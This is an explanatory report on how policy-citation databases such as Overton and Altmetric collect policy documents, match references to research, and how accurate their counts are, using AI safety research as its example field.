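# Policy-Citation Databases as Tools for Tracing AI Safety Research

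## What are policy-citation databases, and why use them to follow AI safety research?

A policy-citation database is a searchable collection of documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks, linked to the research they cite. Two London companies, Overton and Altmetric, built the collections behind most of the products on sale. A user enters a paper, author or institution and gets a count and a list of the policy documents that refer to it.

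Funders and researchers use policy-citation databases to check whether research has reached governments. A foundation might want to know this after paying for five years of work on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The researchers often can't say, because officials seldom tell them when their work has been used. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* (2025), a study of a British maternity research unit, makes this point about medicine, and there is little reason to think AI is different. Nor can anyone read every white paper and committee report that might contain a reference. A database gives a count of references in minutes, but how useful that count is depends on which documents the database holds and where the researchers published.

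### What counts as AI safety research

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing harm. It includes making models withstand deliberately misleading inputs, working out what happens inside them (interpretability), keeping them under human control, and designing rules for the companies that build them. People in the field disagree about what it covers. Its output is scattered across journals, conference proceedings, the preprint server arXiv, reports from AI laboratories, think-tank papers and forum posts.

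Two attempts to list AI safety research produced very different lists. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched Web of Science and Scopus, the two big commercial indexes of academic literature, and followed up references from 11 influential papers. They screened nearly 2,800 candidates and kept 383. They warn that this method misses a lot of work, because safety research often appears first on arXiv, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own, and some communities do much of their discussion on two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* was compiled by going through every arXiv paper on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and every Alignment Forum post, and it organizes about 800 links. The lists cover different years and define the field differently, so their lengths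 aren't comparable. But a funder searching a policy database would be tracing a different body of work depending on which list they used.

### The terms

Overton says on its help pages that there is no generally accepted definition of a policy document. This report uses Overton's own broad definition, which is a text written mainly for or by policymakers and published by a policy-focused body. These texts include technical reports, briefs and speeches as well as legislation, and their publishers include think tanks and some campaigning organisations as well as ministries. Overton judges whether an organisation focuses on policy partly by how often government sources cite it.

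This broad definition matters for the foundation's question because a citation from a think tank that specialises in AI risk raises a safety paper's count by one, just as a citation from a ministry does. Anyone interested specifically in governments has to filter the results by type of organisation.

A policy citation is a reference in a policy document to a piece of research. A recorded citation is one that a database holds, whether or not it is correct. Suppose policy documents cite a research group's papers 100 times, and a database records 80 citations to the group, of which 72 are correct. The database's precision, the share of recorded citations that are correct, is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Its recall, the share of true citations that it records, is 72 out of 100, or 72%. The eight incorrect records are false matches. The database may have missed each of the other 28 citations because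 it never collected the document or because its software did not recognise the reference.

A lot of AI safety work is grey literature, meaning reports, briefs and papers issued outside journals and academic publishers. Think-tank papers are hard to classify because they are both research outputs and policy documents. When a government report cites one, Overton can record this as a policy-to-policy citation, a reference from one policy document to another. Overton indexes these separately from citations to scholarly works, so a search limited to scholarly citations could show no citations for a think-tank paper that several governments had cited.

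A DOI is a permanent identifier registered for a publication, which should still lead to the paper after the publisher has rebuilt its website. Several agencies register DOIs. Most journals use Crossref, while arXiv uses DataCite. Overton relies heavily on Crossref to link policy documents to research, as its founder Euan Adie explained in Crossref's *Drawing on the Research Nexus with Policy documents* (2024). Papers that exist only on arXiv may therefore be harder for Overton to detect.

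### From Altmetric to Overton

Adie also founded Altmetric, which collects mentions of research that ordinary citation counts leave out, such as those in news stories, blog posts and tweets. Altmetric added policy documents in 2014. In its announcement, *Has your work been referenced in public policy?*, the company explained that every policy website stored its documents differently, so its programmers had to write a separate crawler for each. It hoped to track more than 40 sites by the end of that year. Coverage grew slowly at first, reaching 83 major policy sources by the start of 2020, but by 2022 Altmetric had 514, from 60 countries.

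By then Adie had left. He said in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Improving Research Assessment One Tool at a Time* (2024) that he had always enjoyed the policy tracking at Altmetric, and he told Crossref that it had never been the company's main concern. He also gave Brexit and Covid as reasons for starting Overton, since both left people asking what evidence the British government had used. But Covid can only have confirmed the idea, because Overton (2019) announced its private beta on 23 September 2019, some months before the pandemic, after about a year of quiet development with partners.

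Overton said in the announcement that it aimed to help users spot broad trends and find leads. It did not aim to tell the complete story of how research shapes policy, because the relationship is complicated and people will always have to interpret it.

The two companies have the same founder but are now separate. Altmetric belongs to Digital Science, a research-technology company. Overton belongs to Open Policy Ltd, which, according to Overton, has no outside investors and no relationship with Altmetric or its owner.

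### Who wants these counts

Universities are the obvious customers, especially in Britain. Since 2014, the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that informs how public research money is divided among universities, has asked for evidence of effects beyond academia. *Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) notes that 20% of the case studies universities submitted in 2014 came under the topic of informing government policy, and that many of them used citations from policy organisations as evidence. Adie has an obvious interest in the product, but the 20% figure comes from an earlier analysis by others. Most researchers feel much less of this pressure. *The publication-to-policy connection* (Farr, 2026) cites a white paper from the publisher Springer Nature in which only 18% of researchers were assessed on their influence on policy.

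Funders use policy-citation data to see where their money went, and think tanks, which often publish outside journals, use it to see who picks up their reports. Publishers and journalists use it too. The United Nations University's *Following research into the halls of power* describes how its staff tried Overton out of frustration that academic citations showed them only that other academics had noticed their work, not whether it had reached finance ministries or development strategies.

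The maternity study is a good example of careful citation tracing. The researchers listed 110 articles produced with the unit's government funding, searched for each DOI in Overton and then in Altmetric, read every document returned, and merged duplicates and translations. They ended with 134 citations, 115 from Overton and 19 found only in Altmetric. Of the 110 articles, 43 had at least one citation. The median time from publication to citation was 183 weeks, about three and a half years. AI policy may well move faster than childbirth policy, but a funder who finds no citations a year after publication still can't conclude much.

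That 39% success rate is also far above normal, as expected for a unit set up to inform health policy. *Because It Makes an Outsized Impact on Policy* (Gamboa, 2024) gives a baseline from Adie. In a random sample of about a million journal articles from 2011 to 2020, 58% had at least one scholarly citation and 4% had a policy citation. Policy citations were much more common in the social sciences than in physics or chemistry. So a technical AI safety paper with no policy citations is like nearly all published research, and a funder needs a comparison group before treating a low count as failure.

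### Which products exist, and where their data come from

Overton and Altmetric both supply data to other companies' products, so a researcher may well come across policy citations elsewhere. Scopus, Web of Science and Dimensions all now offer them.

| Product | Source of its policy documents | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Its own collection | Full-text search; citations to research and to other policy documents |
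| Altmetric | Its own collection | Policy citations alongside news and social media |
| Dimensions | Altmetric | Citing documents listed on each publication's record |
| PlumX, displayed in Scopus | Overton, plus citations PlumX had gathered earlier | Policy citations on an article's page |
| SciVal | Overton | Counts for researchers and institutions |
| Sage Policy Profiles | Overton | A free account where researchers can look up their own work |
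| BMJ Impact Analytics | Overton, plus extra clinical sources | Health and social care only |
| Web of Science Policy Citation Index | ProQuest Policy File Index, plus sources added since | Policy documents searchable together with papers |

PlumX and SciVal are both products of the publisher Elsevier, which also owns Scopus. PlumX had gathered its own policy citations since 2017, and Plum Analytics' *Measuring Societal Impact with PlumX Metrics and Overton* explains that the company found this hard to do at scale. Overton (2021) announced its link with PlumX that October. The PlumX figures also appear on SSRN, a repository where many law and policy scholars post working papers.

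Dimensions gets its policy data from Altmetric, which is also owned by Digital Science. Digital Science started the collection with more than 360,000 policy documents from about 50 sources. Users of the free version can see which policy documents cite a given paper, but only paying users can search the documents themselves.

Web of Science was the last to add a policy index, which its owner, Clarivate, announced in February 2025 in *Connecting research to real-world outcomes* (2025). The index started with an existing file of reports from hundreds of think tanks, research organisations and advocacy groups, including the RAND Corporation and the World Bank, and Clarivate promised to add more than a hundred further sources that year. The comparison table in Western University's *Scholarly Impact Metrics Available in Different Platforms* lists no policy citations for Google Scholar or OpenAlex,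 two free tools that many people use for academic citations.

Sage Policy Profiles is the cheapest place for an individual safety researcher to begin, but it has limits that matter in this field. According to Overton's *Data collaborations*, it displays only some policy-to-policy citations and does not suit anyone who wants to find grey literature or study policy trends. To follow research through a think tank into a government report, a researcher needs the main Overton application.

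The eight products draw on three main collections: Overton's, Altmetric's and Clarivate's. Scopus and SciVal both take their policy citations from Overton, so if both show that governments have cited a paper, that is only one piece of evidence. Counts from different collections can vary widely. In *Research Impact beyond the Academia 2*, a post for the University of Hong Kong's libraries, Ng looked up the same papers in three products on 10 March 2025. An early and very widely cited article on the clinical characteristics of Covid in China had 304 policy citations in SciVal, 111 in Altmetric and 2 in Web of Science. The Web of Science index had been announced less than two weeks earlier, which probably accounts for much of its low count. Newness doesn't explain the gap between 304 and 111, since the Overton and Altmetric collections were both years old.

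Even products with the same supplier can differ in coverage. Ng reports that by November 2024 SciVal had connected about 880,000 Overton documents to its own records, when Overton held more than ten million. This is probably because SciVal leaves out documents that cite nothing in Scopus. SciVal and Overton counts for the same author therefore may not match.

### How large Overton is now

According to its help pages, Overton held more than 22 million documents from over 2,700 sources in April 2026, with about 28 million citations to works with DOIs and about 10 million citations between policy documents. Overton counts each website as one source, even if many organisations publish on it. Every British government department publishes on gov.uk, which counts once, while each Australian department has its own site and counts separately. The 2,700 sources are therefore compatible with the more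 than 30,000 organisations that Szomszor and Adie reported for the end of 2021. In an undated account, United Nations University staff mention some 27 million documents, a figure they got when a faulty query returned what looked like the entire database. Their trial may have taken place after April 2026, or the query may have counted items differently.

The collection has grown nearly fivefold from the 4.5 million documents that Szomszor and Adie worked with, which cited 3.6 million distinct scholarly works. Adie, Hart and Shamash (2026), in *Characterising the policy landscape*, put the number of cited works at about 7 million, roughly double the earlier figure. Many of the added documents must therefore cite little research, or research that other documents had already cited.

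This growth complicates comparisons over time. Szomszor and Adie point out that the number of documents in Overton may rise because more are available on the web to collect, even if governments are not publishing more. A paper's citation count can rise for the same reason. If a safety paper had five policy citations in 2022 and has fifteen today, some of the extra ten may come from documents that existed in 2022 but that Overton had not yet collected. Sorting the citing documents by publication date shows which ones were published after 2022.

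## How does a reference in a policy document become a recorded citation?

Overton and Altmetric both download policy documents, search them for anything that looks like a reference to research, and try to match each one to a publication. Software does most of this work. Either system can miss a reference at any stage, and because they work differently, they tend to miss different ones.

### Collecting the documents

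Overton's staff add each source by hand and set up filters for the kinds of publication listed in Overton's collection criteria. They always try to get reports, working papers, policy briefs and testimony that anyone can download. They leave out files behind a login or paywall, and even free files if the website asks for an email address first. They also exclude journal articles, statistical tables and most news items. They include blog posts only if the posts discuss policy, and are still adding these. If a government published a report on AI only as an interactive website, with nothing to download, Overton would normally not collect it, and the research it cited would gain no citations from it.

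A single policy document can consist of several PDFs, such as a summary, an appendix and a French translation. Overton processes each file separately and then groups them. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 17.5 million policy documents, made up of more than 19.6 million PDFs, in a June 2025 copy of the database. Overton's citation count is the number of policy documents that cite a work, so a report that cites a paper in both its summary and its appendix should add only one. But each record in Overton's bulk data describes one PDF, so researchers who use that data have to group the files themselves, or they may count the same report twice.

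### Spotting a reference and matching it

A journal article normally has one reference list in one style. Policy documents are messier. Adie told Crossref that a single document can refer to its sources in four or five different ways, sometimes with important details missing. Many documents have no bibliography at all. Overton therefore searches the whole text, following a procedure set out in Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*

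The software first splits the text into chunks, usually paragraphs. It checks each chunk for features that references tend to have, such as italics, apparent author names, journal names, or phrases like "et al." and "op. cit." It scores each feature and processes a chunk further only if its scores add up to a certain total.

Overton doesn't publish the scores, but suppose that author names are worth 3 points, a journal name 3 and italics 1, and that a paragraph needs 5 to pass. A footnote with an author, a journal and italics would score 7 and pass, while a sentence with only a ship's name in italics would score 1 and fail. A footnote that reads "See Smith's recent paper on deceptive models" would score 3 and also fail, although a human reader could probably find the paper.

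If a paragraph passes, the software tries to extract the parts of the reference, including the title, year and source (the journal, for an article), and uses them to search Crossref. It scores each result by its similarity to the original paragraph. If a work scores above a second threshold, Overton treats it as a match and records its DOI.

The last comparison uses the original paragraph as well as the extracted parts, which probably makes the system more tolerant of extraction errors. If the software mistakes a publisher's name for part of the title, the search may still find the right work, which can then be compared with the full wording.

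According to *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022), every research publication that Overton records as cited must have a DOI. Overton's matching page says it can't match a paper that Crossref doesn't index, unless Overton holds the paper as a policy document. But its bulk-data page says that many of the cited DOIs come from DataCite or the EU's Publications Office. These statements are hard to reconcile if Overton identifies research only by searching Crossref. It probably also reads some links directly, since a link that contains a DOI already identifies the work. The bulk-data page does say that "solid" citations between policy documents are usually links.

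Overton last updated its matching page in February 2024. It announced no change to the procedure in its release notes (Overton, 2025) or in *Release notes for 2026* (Overton, 2026), which run to June.

### What a stricter threshold costs

A government report might cite ten journal articles and also mention two newspaper articles in a format much like a journal reference. Crossref has no record of the newspaper articles, but a search for them will still return whatever research looks most similar. The figures below are invented and show what might happen as Overton raises the similarity score it requires.

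| Similarity required (out of 100) | Correct matches | False matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 2 | 83% | 100% |
| 80 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 90 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 60% |

The strictest setting removes both false matches but also loses four real references, most likely ones with typing errors or missing details. The first threshold, which decides whether a paragraph looks like a reference, involves the same trade-off. If Overton sets it too high, it never searches for some real references. If it sets it too low, it searches for many paragraphs that aren't references, and some of those searches will produce a convincing but false match.

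Overton sets higher targets for precision than for recall, accepting more missed references to avoid wrong ones. It is even stricter with paragraphs in languages other than English. A funder can therefore put more trust in a citation that Overton shows than in the absence of one.

### How Overton finds citations between policy documents

For policy-to-policy citations, the software follows the same steps but searches Overton's own index instead of Crossref. A think tank's report on AI safety that has no DOI can therefore gain citations in Overton only if Overton collects the report.

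Murat and colleagues found about 7.8 million references to policy documents, compared with 23.7 million to research. Recent policy documents were more likely than older ones to contain references to other policy documents. They suggest this may be because Overton now has more documents to match references against. Older documents may have cited many policy papers that Overton never collected. Citation counts for AI think tanks can therefore rise as the collection grows, as can those for research papers.

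Documents with the same title cause another problem. If every issue of a series is called "Quarterly Report", Overton uses the authors and years to tell the issues apart, but it sometimes credits the wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence written for governments, has had more than one edition under nearly the same title, so its citations could be credited to the wrong edition. Anyone counting citations to one edition should check the others too.

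Some citations between policy documents are in Overton's bulk data but not on its website. This happens when Overton couldn't fully download the cited document, or when the document's title or date failed Overton's checks. Overton keeps the citation because it is valid, but hides the cited document, which it calls a "ghost". A think tank could search the website for its own report and find nothing, even though Overton had recorded a government's link to it.

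### Finding the sentence that cites the work

A citation count doesn't show why a document cited a paper. A white paper might use a study of language models to argue for compulsory testing, or only list it as further reading. To help users tell the difference, Overton tries to show the passage in which a document uses each reference, which it calls a citation context.

The software looks for contexts only in documents with a clear bibliography. It searches the main text for markers that point to items in the bibliography, including superscript numbers, numbers in square or round brackets, and names in brackets, such as "(Smith 2020)". It also handles ranges, so "[18–20]" counts as a reference to item 19. Outside brackets, it recognises a few phrases such as "see Smith 2019", mostly in captions, quotations and footnotes.

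Overton doesn't try to identify references marked only by a bare number. In a sentence such as "We reviewed 12 studies 4 and found 2 errors", a person can see that 4 is probably the reference, but Overton's software can't. It doesn't support numbered footnotes either, which is a serious gap for anyone studying governments, since official reports often put their references in footnotes.

The software also drops a marker that could refer to more than one work. If the bibliography has two papers by Smith from 2020, Overton ignores "Smith 2020" but accepts "Smith 2020a". It also compares the year in the text with the year in Crossref's record and allows a difference of only a year or two. This can cause problems for AI papers, which often appear on arXiv well before a journal publishes them. If a report cites a preprint as "Smith 2019" and Overton matches the bibliography entry to a journal version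 from 2023, it will show no context.

Even when the context is missing, Overton records the reference and gives the page where it found it, so the user can open the PDF and read the passage. Since July 2025, users have also been able to export these page numbers through Overton's API, which lets other software retrieve its data.

### Where the affiliations and funders come from

A DOI identifies a paper, but a university or foundation wants to find all the papers it supported. Crossref's records often lack the information needed to do this. Adie told Crossref that so many articles have no affiliations listed that Overton has to get them from elsewhere. Overton uses OpenAlex, a free database, for information about authors, their institutions and their funders.

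Overton acknowledges that errors in OpenAlex carry over into its own database. These errors can stop a user from finding a policy document's citation of a paper, though they don't affect whether the citation is recorded. Suppose a foundation paid for a paper on AI evaluations, but OpenAlex lists no funder for it. A search for the foundation's name will miss the paper, while a search for the paper's DOI will still find its policy citations. Overton warns that funding data are patchy and more reliable for Britain and the United States than elsewhere. A foundation that has a list of its grantees' publications should therefore search by DOI, as the maternity researchers did.

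Overton and OpenAlex both identify institutions using the Research Organization Registry (ROR), which gives each organisation a permanent identifier. This lets the software treat "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" as the same place. Overton switched to ROR across its site in May 2026, so searches for an institution may give different results even without new citations.

### How Altmetric does it

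Altmetric's process begins in much the same way. After a source's crawler, or scraper, downloads a document, the software extracts the text and basic details such as the title. Altmetric updates each policy source at least once a month, according to its *Attention sources update frequency and collection methods*.

Altmetric says it first searches a policy document's text for links and publication identifiers, such as DOIs, and then tries to match written references against Crossref. A link or identifier normally identifies the cited work, even if the title is misspelt. Written references are harder to match, and it isn't clear how strict Altmetric now is with them. When it started tracking policy documents in 2014, it searched them line by line and kept only references that pointed unambiguously to an article in Crossref or PubMed, a database of medical research. Liu, Konkiel and Williams's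 *Understanding the impact of research on policy using Altmetric data* describes an early version of the software that looked for DOIs, English article titles, journal names and authors, and accepted only exact matches. In January 2023, the company said only that it tries to match as many references as it accurately can.

Altmetric also searches policy documents for ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. It once accepted any long number that matched an ISBN, including some from statistical tables, and so recorded citations to books that had nothing to do with the document. According to Altmetric's *Improved logic to track ISBNs in policy documents*, the software now accepts a number only if "ISBN" comes before it. After Altmetric reprocessed its collection in October 2024, the number of policy documents with at least one mention of research fell from 287,501 to 282,048. The total number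 of mentions rose by about 29,000, presumably because the reprocessing also picked up references that Altmetric had missed. The new rule will miss a real ISBN printed without the letters, but Altmetric thinks this is rare.

### Is a link to arXiv enough for Altmetric?

When a policy document links to a paper on arXiv, Altmetric should record the link as a citation. None of its help pages gives this example, but together they describe every step required.

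According to Altmetric, its software scans policy PDFs for links to the websites it supports, which include arXiv. It then visits each linked page and reads the meta tags, which are labels in the page's code, to identify the publication. Under Altmetric's *Required metadata for content tracking*, a page needs at least two of these tags, one of which must be an identifier. An arXiv number counts as an identifier, so the paper doesn't need a DOI. arXiv's abstract pages, which show a paper's title, authors and summary, have the required tags. Pin Pin Yeo and Aaron Tay, librarians at Singapore Management University, advise researchers who want Altmetric to count a mention to link directly to pages such as arXiv records.

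Altmetric can record a link as a citation only if it tracks the organisation that published the policy document and its software can extract the link from the file. A link to a paper's PDF on arXiv is less certain to work than a link to its abstract page. A PDF doesn't have the web-page tags that Altmetric says it reads, so the software would have to identify the paper from the web address alone.

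Altmetric's *Tracking attention to research* says that a document can mention a publication in its text without linking to it, but strongly recommends a link. The link matters more for a paper that is only on arXiv, because Crossref has no record to match against the written reference. A printed arXiv number might be enough, since Altmetric also searches policy documents for identifiers, but it is unclear from its account whether these include arXiv numbers.

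### Following one footnote through both systems

Suppose a ministry publishes a report on AI regulation with this as footnote 12:

> B. Gyevnar and A. Kasirzadeh, "AI Saftey for Everyone", *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025.

The article is real, and is the literature review described earlier. The footnote misspells "safety", leaves out the volume number, and has no link or DOI.

If Overton has collected the report, its software should easily spot the footnote. The footnote contains author names, a journal name and italics, which would score 7 on the invented scale above, and a paragraph needs only 5. The software then extracts the title, journal and year and searches Crossref. The journal and most of the title are correct, so the real article should be among the results. When the software compares that article with the footnote, the only difference is two swapped letters in one word, so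 Overton would probably record the citation.

Overton says it generally handles informal references, such as those with misspelt titles or missing volume numbers, better than Altmetric does. The company is comparing itself with a competitor and gives no figures on that page. Still, a system that accepts close matches should handle spelling mistakes better than one that requires exact matches.

A user who looks up the article in Overton would then see the ministry's report, the text of the footnote and its page number. Overton probably wouldn't show the sentence that the footnote supports, because it doesn't handle numbered footnotes. The user would have to open the PDF to find out whether the ministry relied on the article or disagreed with it.

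Altmetric can record the citation only if it has a scraper for the ministry's website. If it does, its software will find no link or identifier in the footnote and will have to match the text against Crossref. If Altmetric still requires an exact match on the title, it will miss the citation because of the spelling mistake. If it now allows small differences, the authors and journal might be enough to identify the article. Altmetric doesn't publish enough detail to tell which would happen.

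If the ministry had added the DOI, Altmetric would probably have recorded the citation despite the misspelling. A link to the article's arXiv abstract page should work too.

Suppose the ministry had dropped the footnote and written "a recent review found gaps in the field", with the words "recent review" linked to the article. Altmetric could follow the link. Overton's software would find no author, title or journal in the sentence to score, so Overton would record the citation only if it also reads the link.

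## How many recorded citations are wrong, and how many are missed?

Overton aims to get at most 2% of its matches wrong and to miss at most 20% of references to research. No outside researcher seems to have tested whether it meets these targets. The best independent evidence is about Altmetric. In a sample from 2018, about 13% of the citations it recorded were either to works the policy document didn't cite or from a document to itself, though Altmetric has changed a good deal since then.

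### The arithmetic

Written as formulas, the two measures are:

- Precision = correct recorded citations ÷ all recorded citations
- Recall = correct recorded citations ÷ all true citations

A user sees only the number of recorded citations, which depends on both:

- Recorded citations = true citations × recall ÷ precision

Suppose policy documents cite a research group's papers 50 times. With 80% recall, the database finds 40 of these citations and misses 10. If its precision is 98%, meaning that 98% of the citations it lists are correct, it lists about 41, and about one is false. If its precision is 87%, it lists about 46, and six are false.

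The count of 46 is closer to the true figure of 50, even though it comes from the less accurate database. False matches and missed references partly cancel out in a total, so a count can be about right even when many of the citations in it are wrong.

### Overton's targets

Overton aims for at least 98% precision, which it calls accuracy, and at least 80% recall for scholarly works across the whole database. It says results vary with each source's citation style, and reports recall of 95% or more for most English-language policy sources citing journal articles.

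These are the company's own figures, from a help page last updated in February 2024. Overton doesn't explain there how many references it checked or how it determined what each document actually cited. It also doesn't make clear whether it counts a paper missing from Crossref as a miss. If it leaves such papers out of the calculation, recall could be much lower for a field that publishes heavily on arXiv.

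The 95% figure applies to journal articles, but a report on AI safety may also cite conference papers, preprints and company reports. The 80% figure is therefore a safer starting point for this field, though it may still be too high.

If Overton only just met both targets, about 475,000 of the 23.7 million references to research that Murat and colleagues counted would be false matches, and the software would have missed another 5.8 million real references.

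### The audit of Altmetric

The most thorough check of either database is by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate are policy document mentions?* They used Altmetric data from 8 June 2018, when the database held about 1.39 million policy citations from 79 sources. They randomly selected up to 30 documents from each source, then took one recorded citation from each document, for a total of 2,079 records.

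Two people coded the whole sample. For each record, they opened the policy document, searched it for the publication, and compared the details in the document, in Altmetric and in the publication itself. They agreed on 98% of the records and found at least one error in 73% of the sample.

That sounds disastrous, but most of the errors wouldn't affect a citation count. Some records had more than one.

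| Error | Records | Share of sample | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altmetric shows wrong details, such as authors or dates | 1,080 | 52% | Mostly the supplier of publication data, chiefly Crossref |
| The document doesn't cite the work, or cites only itself | 261 | 13% | Altmetric's software |
| The policy document gives wrong details for the work | 169 | 8% | The document's authors |
| The link to the policy document doesn't lead to it | 104 | 5% | Changes to the policy website |

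Yu and colleagues call the errors in the top row transcription errors. In 681 of these records, Altmetric listed the same authors twice, once with full names and once with initials. Others had a title cut off after the colon or a publication date that differed from the journal's. Yu and colleagues mostly blame the outside data, though they suspect the duplicated authors came from the way Altmetric merged its records. In either case, the policy document may still have cited the work.

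Mistakes in the policy documents themselves included writing 2009 for 1999 and misspelling a researcher's surname. Altmetric often hides such mistakes because it displays the supplier's details instead of the document's wording. The sample contained only references that Altmetric had matched, so it excluded any that were too garbled for the software to recognise. The 8% therefore probably understates how often references in policy documents are wrong.

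Broken links are mostly a nuisance. Altmetric told Yu and colleagues that it deliberately keeps records whose links have broken, because policymakers sometimes withdraw documents for good reasons, such as medical guidance going out of date, and researchers still want to know they were cited. Users who can't open the document have to trust that Altmetric matched the citation correctly. Anyone who needs a citation as evidence should save a copy of the document while it's online.

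### Where the false matches came from

The 261 false matches are the serious problem because each adds a citation that doesn't exist. In 57 of them, the software recorded a policy document as citing itself. Reports often include a suggested citation to show readers how to refer to them, and the software wrongly counted this as a reference to another work. A think tank that registers a DOI for each of its AI reports and prints a suggested citation in each could gain one false citation per report.

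In the other 204 cases, the publication wasn't in the document's references. One publication was titled "Disability living allowance", which is also the name of a British welfare benefit, and the document had only used the phrase. A paper called "AI governance" could be wrongly recorded in the same way. In another case, a DOI was split over two lines, so the software read only the first part and recorded an unrelated publication. Yu and colleagues couldn't explain most of the 204.

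Small sources counted for much more in the sample than in the database, so the 13% figure is not the share of all Altmetric's policy citations that were false. The World Health Organization, for example, supplied 17% of the citations in the database but could supply at most 30 of the 2,079 sampled records (1.4%).

Taking one citation from each document also gave extra weight to documents with few references. If a document's only recorded citation was to itself, that error was sampled whenever the document was. In a document with 300 recorded citations, the same error had a 1 in 300 chance of being sampled. For this reason, the false-match rate across the whole database was probably below 13%, although a high error rate at one of the largest sources could have raised it above that. The 13% figure may be more useful for short policy briefs with few references.

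### What Altmetric has changed since

Yu and colleagues looked again at some of the faulty records in June 2019, in what they describe as a random but not systematic check. Most of the errors in authors, dates and journal titles seemed to be gone, but the false matches were still there.

Altmetric fixed one cause of wrong citations in October 2024 with its stricter rule for ISBNs, which cut the number of policy documents with a recorded mention by 1.9%. Altmetric drops a document only if all its mentions were wrong, so at least that many documents were included only because of false matches to books. Others presumably had both real and false mentions, so they stayed. The company didn't say how many false mentions it removed.

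After the fix, Altmetric held more than 4.4 million policy mentions, over three times as many as when Yu and colleagues took their sample. Its precision could now be higher or lower than 87%, and there seems to be no newer audit that measures it.

### One university's most-cited papers

In *What Can Altmetric.com Tell Us About Policy Citations of Research?*, Tattersall and Carroll (2018) examined Altmetric's data on their own university, Sheffield. In data up to February 2017, Altmetric listed 1,463 Sheffield publications with at least one policy citation. They checked in depth only the 21 publications with five or more policy citations, and discarded seven. They concluded that perhaps a third of such a dataset could be wrong.

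That overstates the number of matching errors. Only two of the seven involved policy documents that had cited a different paper with the same or a very similar title. Four had no Sheffield author, and one merely named a Sheffield academic in a long list of collaborators. Some of these came from the university's own records, because three researchers had claimed papers that weren't theirs and later rejected them.

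The two wrong papers out of 21 also can't be used to estimate the error rate among the other 1,442. Tattersall and Carroll chose the papers with the highest citation counts, and a paper's count can be high because it includes citations that belong to another paper.

For the 14 remaining papers, Tattersall and Carroll's tables list 117 citing policy documents (their text gives 175, without explaining the difference). Of the 117, 16 were duplicates and four were ordinary journal articles that Altmetric had classed as policy documents. Removing these 20 lowers the total by 17%. The duplicates were concentrated in a few papers, and one public health article went from seven citing documents to three. Altmetric's 2024 fix dealt only with book numbers, so users should still look for duplicates.

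### Has anyone checked Overton?

Outside researchers have tested parts of Overton, but none of the tests gives its precision or recall. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* reports that Yin and colleagues, in a study published in 2021, compared Overton's links between policy and science with those in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large publication database that Microsoft built separately, and found "remarkable consistencies". This is reassuring because two systems that use different methods are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, though both could miss the same references, such as those in footnotes. The climate study gives no error rate from the comparison, and Overton has grown several times over since then.

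Szomszor and Adie, who runs Overton, compared its citation counts with the number of policy outcomes that British researchers had reported to their funders. Across 67,702 funded projects, the correlation was 0.42. It fell to 0.32 when they counted only reports of citations, even though citations are what Overton records. Only about 1% of projects reported a citation, and researchers often don't know that a government has cited them, so the comparison shows little about how well Overton's software matches references.

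In *+Policy Network Policy Impacts*, Bradburn, Gurdal and Velez of Virginia Tech used Overton in the summer of 2024 to assess a network of the university's own researchers. They searched for 3,188 DOIs, found policy citations for 484 of the publications, and kept 416 (86%). They dropped 66 because none of the authors was at Virginia Tech and two because of their dates. The 86% therefore doesn't measure Overton's precision, since a paper could be dropped even if every recorded citation to it was correct.

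They also found that an Overton search can miss citations that are in the database, an error that neither precision nor recall normally covers. When they searched for one researcher individually, Overton returned two cited articles that their large batch search had left out. Two members of the team then repeated the batch search an hour apart and got matching results that included all of the researcher's citations. Someone with a list of 20 safety papers can guard against this error by searching for each DOI separately.

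No independent audit of Overton's matching seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Murat and colleagues, who published the largest recent study of Overton's references, kept a cited DOI only if it appeared in at least one of four academic databases. This filter removes DOIs that lead nowhere, but not real DOIs that Overton has attached to the wrong reference.

### Why missed references are harder to count

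Anyone can estimate precision by opening a sample of the citing documents. To estimate recall, someone has to read policy documents, list all the research they cite, and check which of those references the database holds. The checks at Sheffield and Virginia Tech and the audit by Yu and colleagues started from citations that a database had already recorded, so they provide almost no evidence about the ones it had missed.

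Searching two databases gives a rough upper limit on the share of citations each one records. The British maternity researchers found 134 citations to their unit's work, of which 19 were only in Altmetric. Overton therefore had at most 86% of the true total, and less if both databases missed some. Overton may never have collected some of the documents containing those 19 citations, so this doesn't contradict its targets, which concern matching.

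Academic databases miss citations too, though apparently fewer. Yu and colleagues cite a 2014 study that put the rate for Web of Science at 6%.

### Other errors that distort a count

When Overton matches a citation to the wrong report in a series whose editions share a title, it records a false citation for one edition and misses a real one for another. The total for the series stays correct, so the error affects comparisons between editions but not assessments of the whole series.

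Searching by author name causes errors even if citations are matched to papers perfectly. Overton explains that publishers may record one person as "Alice Smith", "A Smith" and "AB Smith", and it can't reliably tell they are the same researcher. A search for one version will miss papers listed under the others, and a search for "A Smith" will also return papers by Andrew Smith and Anita Smith. Overton suggests searching by DOI or by ORCID, a permanent identifier for a researcher.

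Dates can also be wrong. After consulting Adie, the climate study left out policy documents dated 1 January 1970, 2 January 1970 or 1 July 2002, because the dates were placeholders or many of the documents had come out later. A few documents like these could make a paper's influence seem to begin at the wrong time.

Users can also find false matches by looking for reports that appear to cite papers published later, such as a 2021 report citing a 2023 paper. Szomszor and Adie deleted all such cases from their analysis of citation delays. For AI safety research, deleting them all would remove some correct citations, because Overton can match a cited preprint to its later journal version, so these cases are worth checking by hand.

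### Why errors matter more for a small field

Suppose governments and think tanks have cited a line of research on AI deception five times, and a database has an 80% chance of finding each citation. It will find four on average, but it will find all five only 33% of the time and three or fewer 26% of the time. Two research agendas with the same number of true citations could easily show five and three in the database, and a funder might wrongly conclude that one had done much better.

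If a database missed a fifth of all citations, it would record about 4,000 of a field's 5,000 true citations, and chance alone would rarely move that count by more than 60. Comparisons between large fields would still be fair if the database missed the same share in every field.

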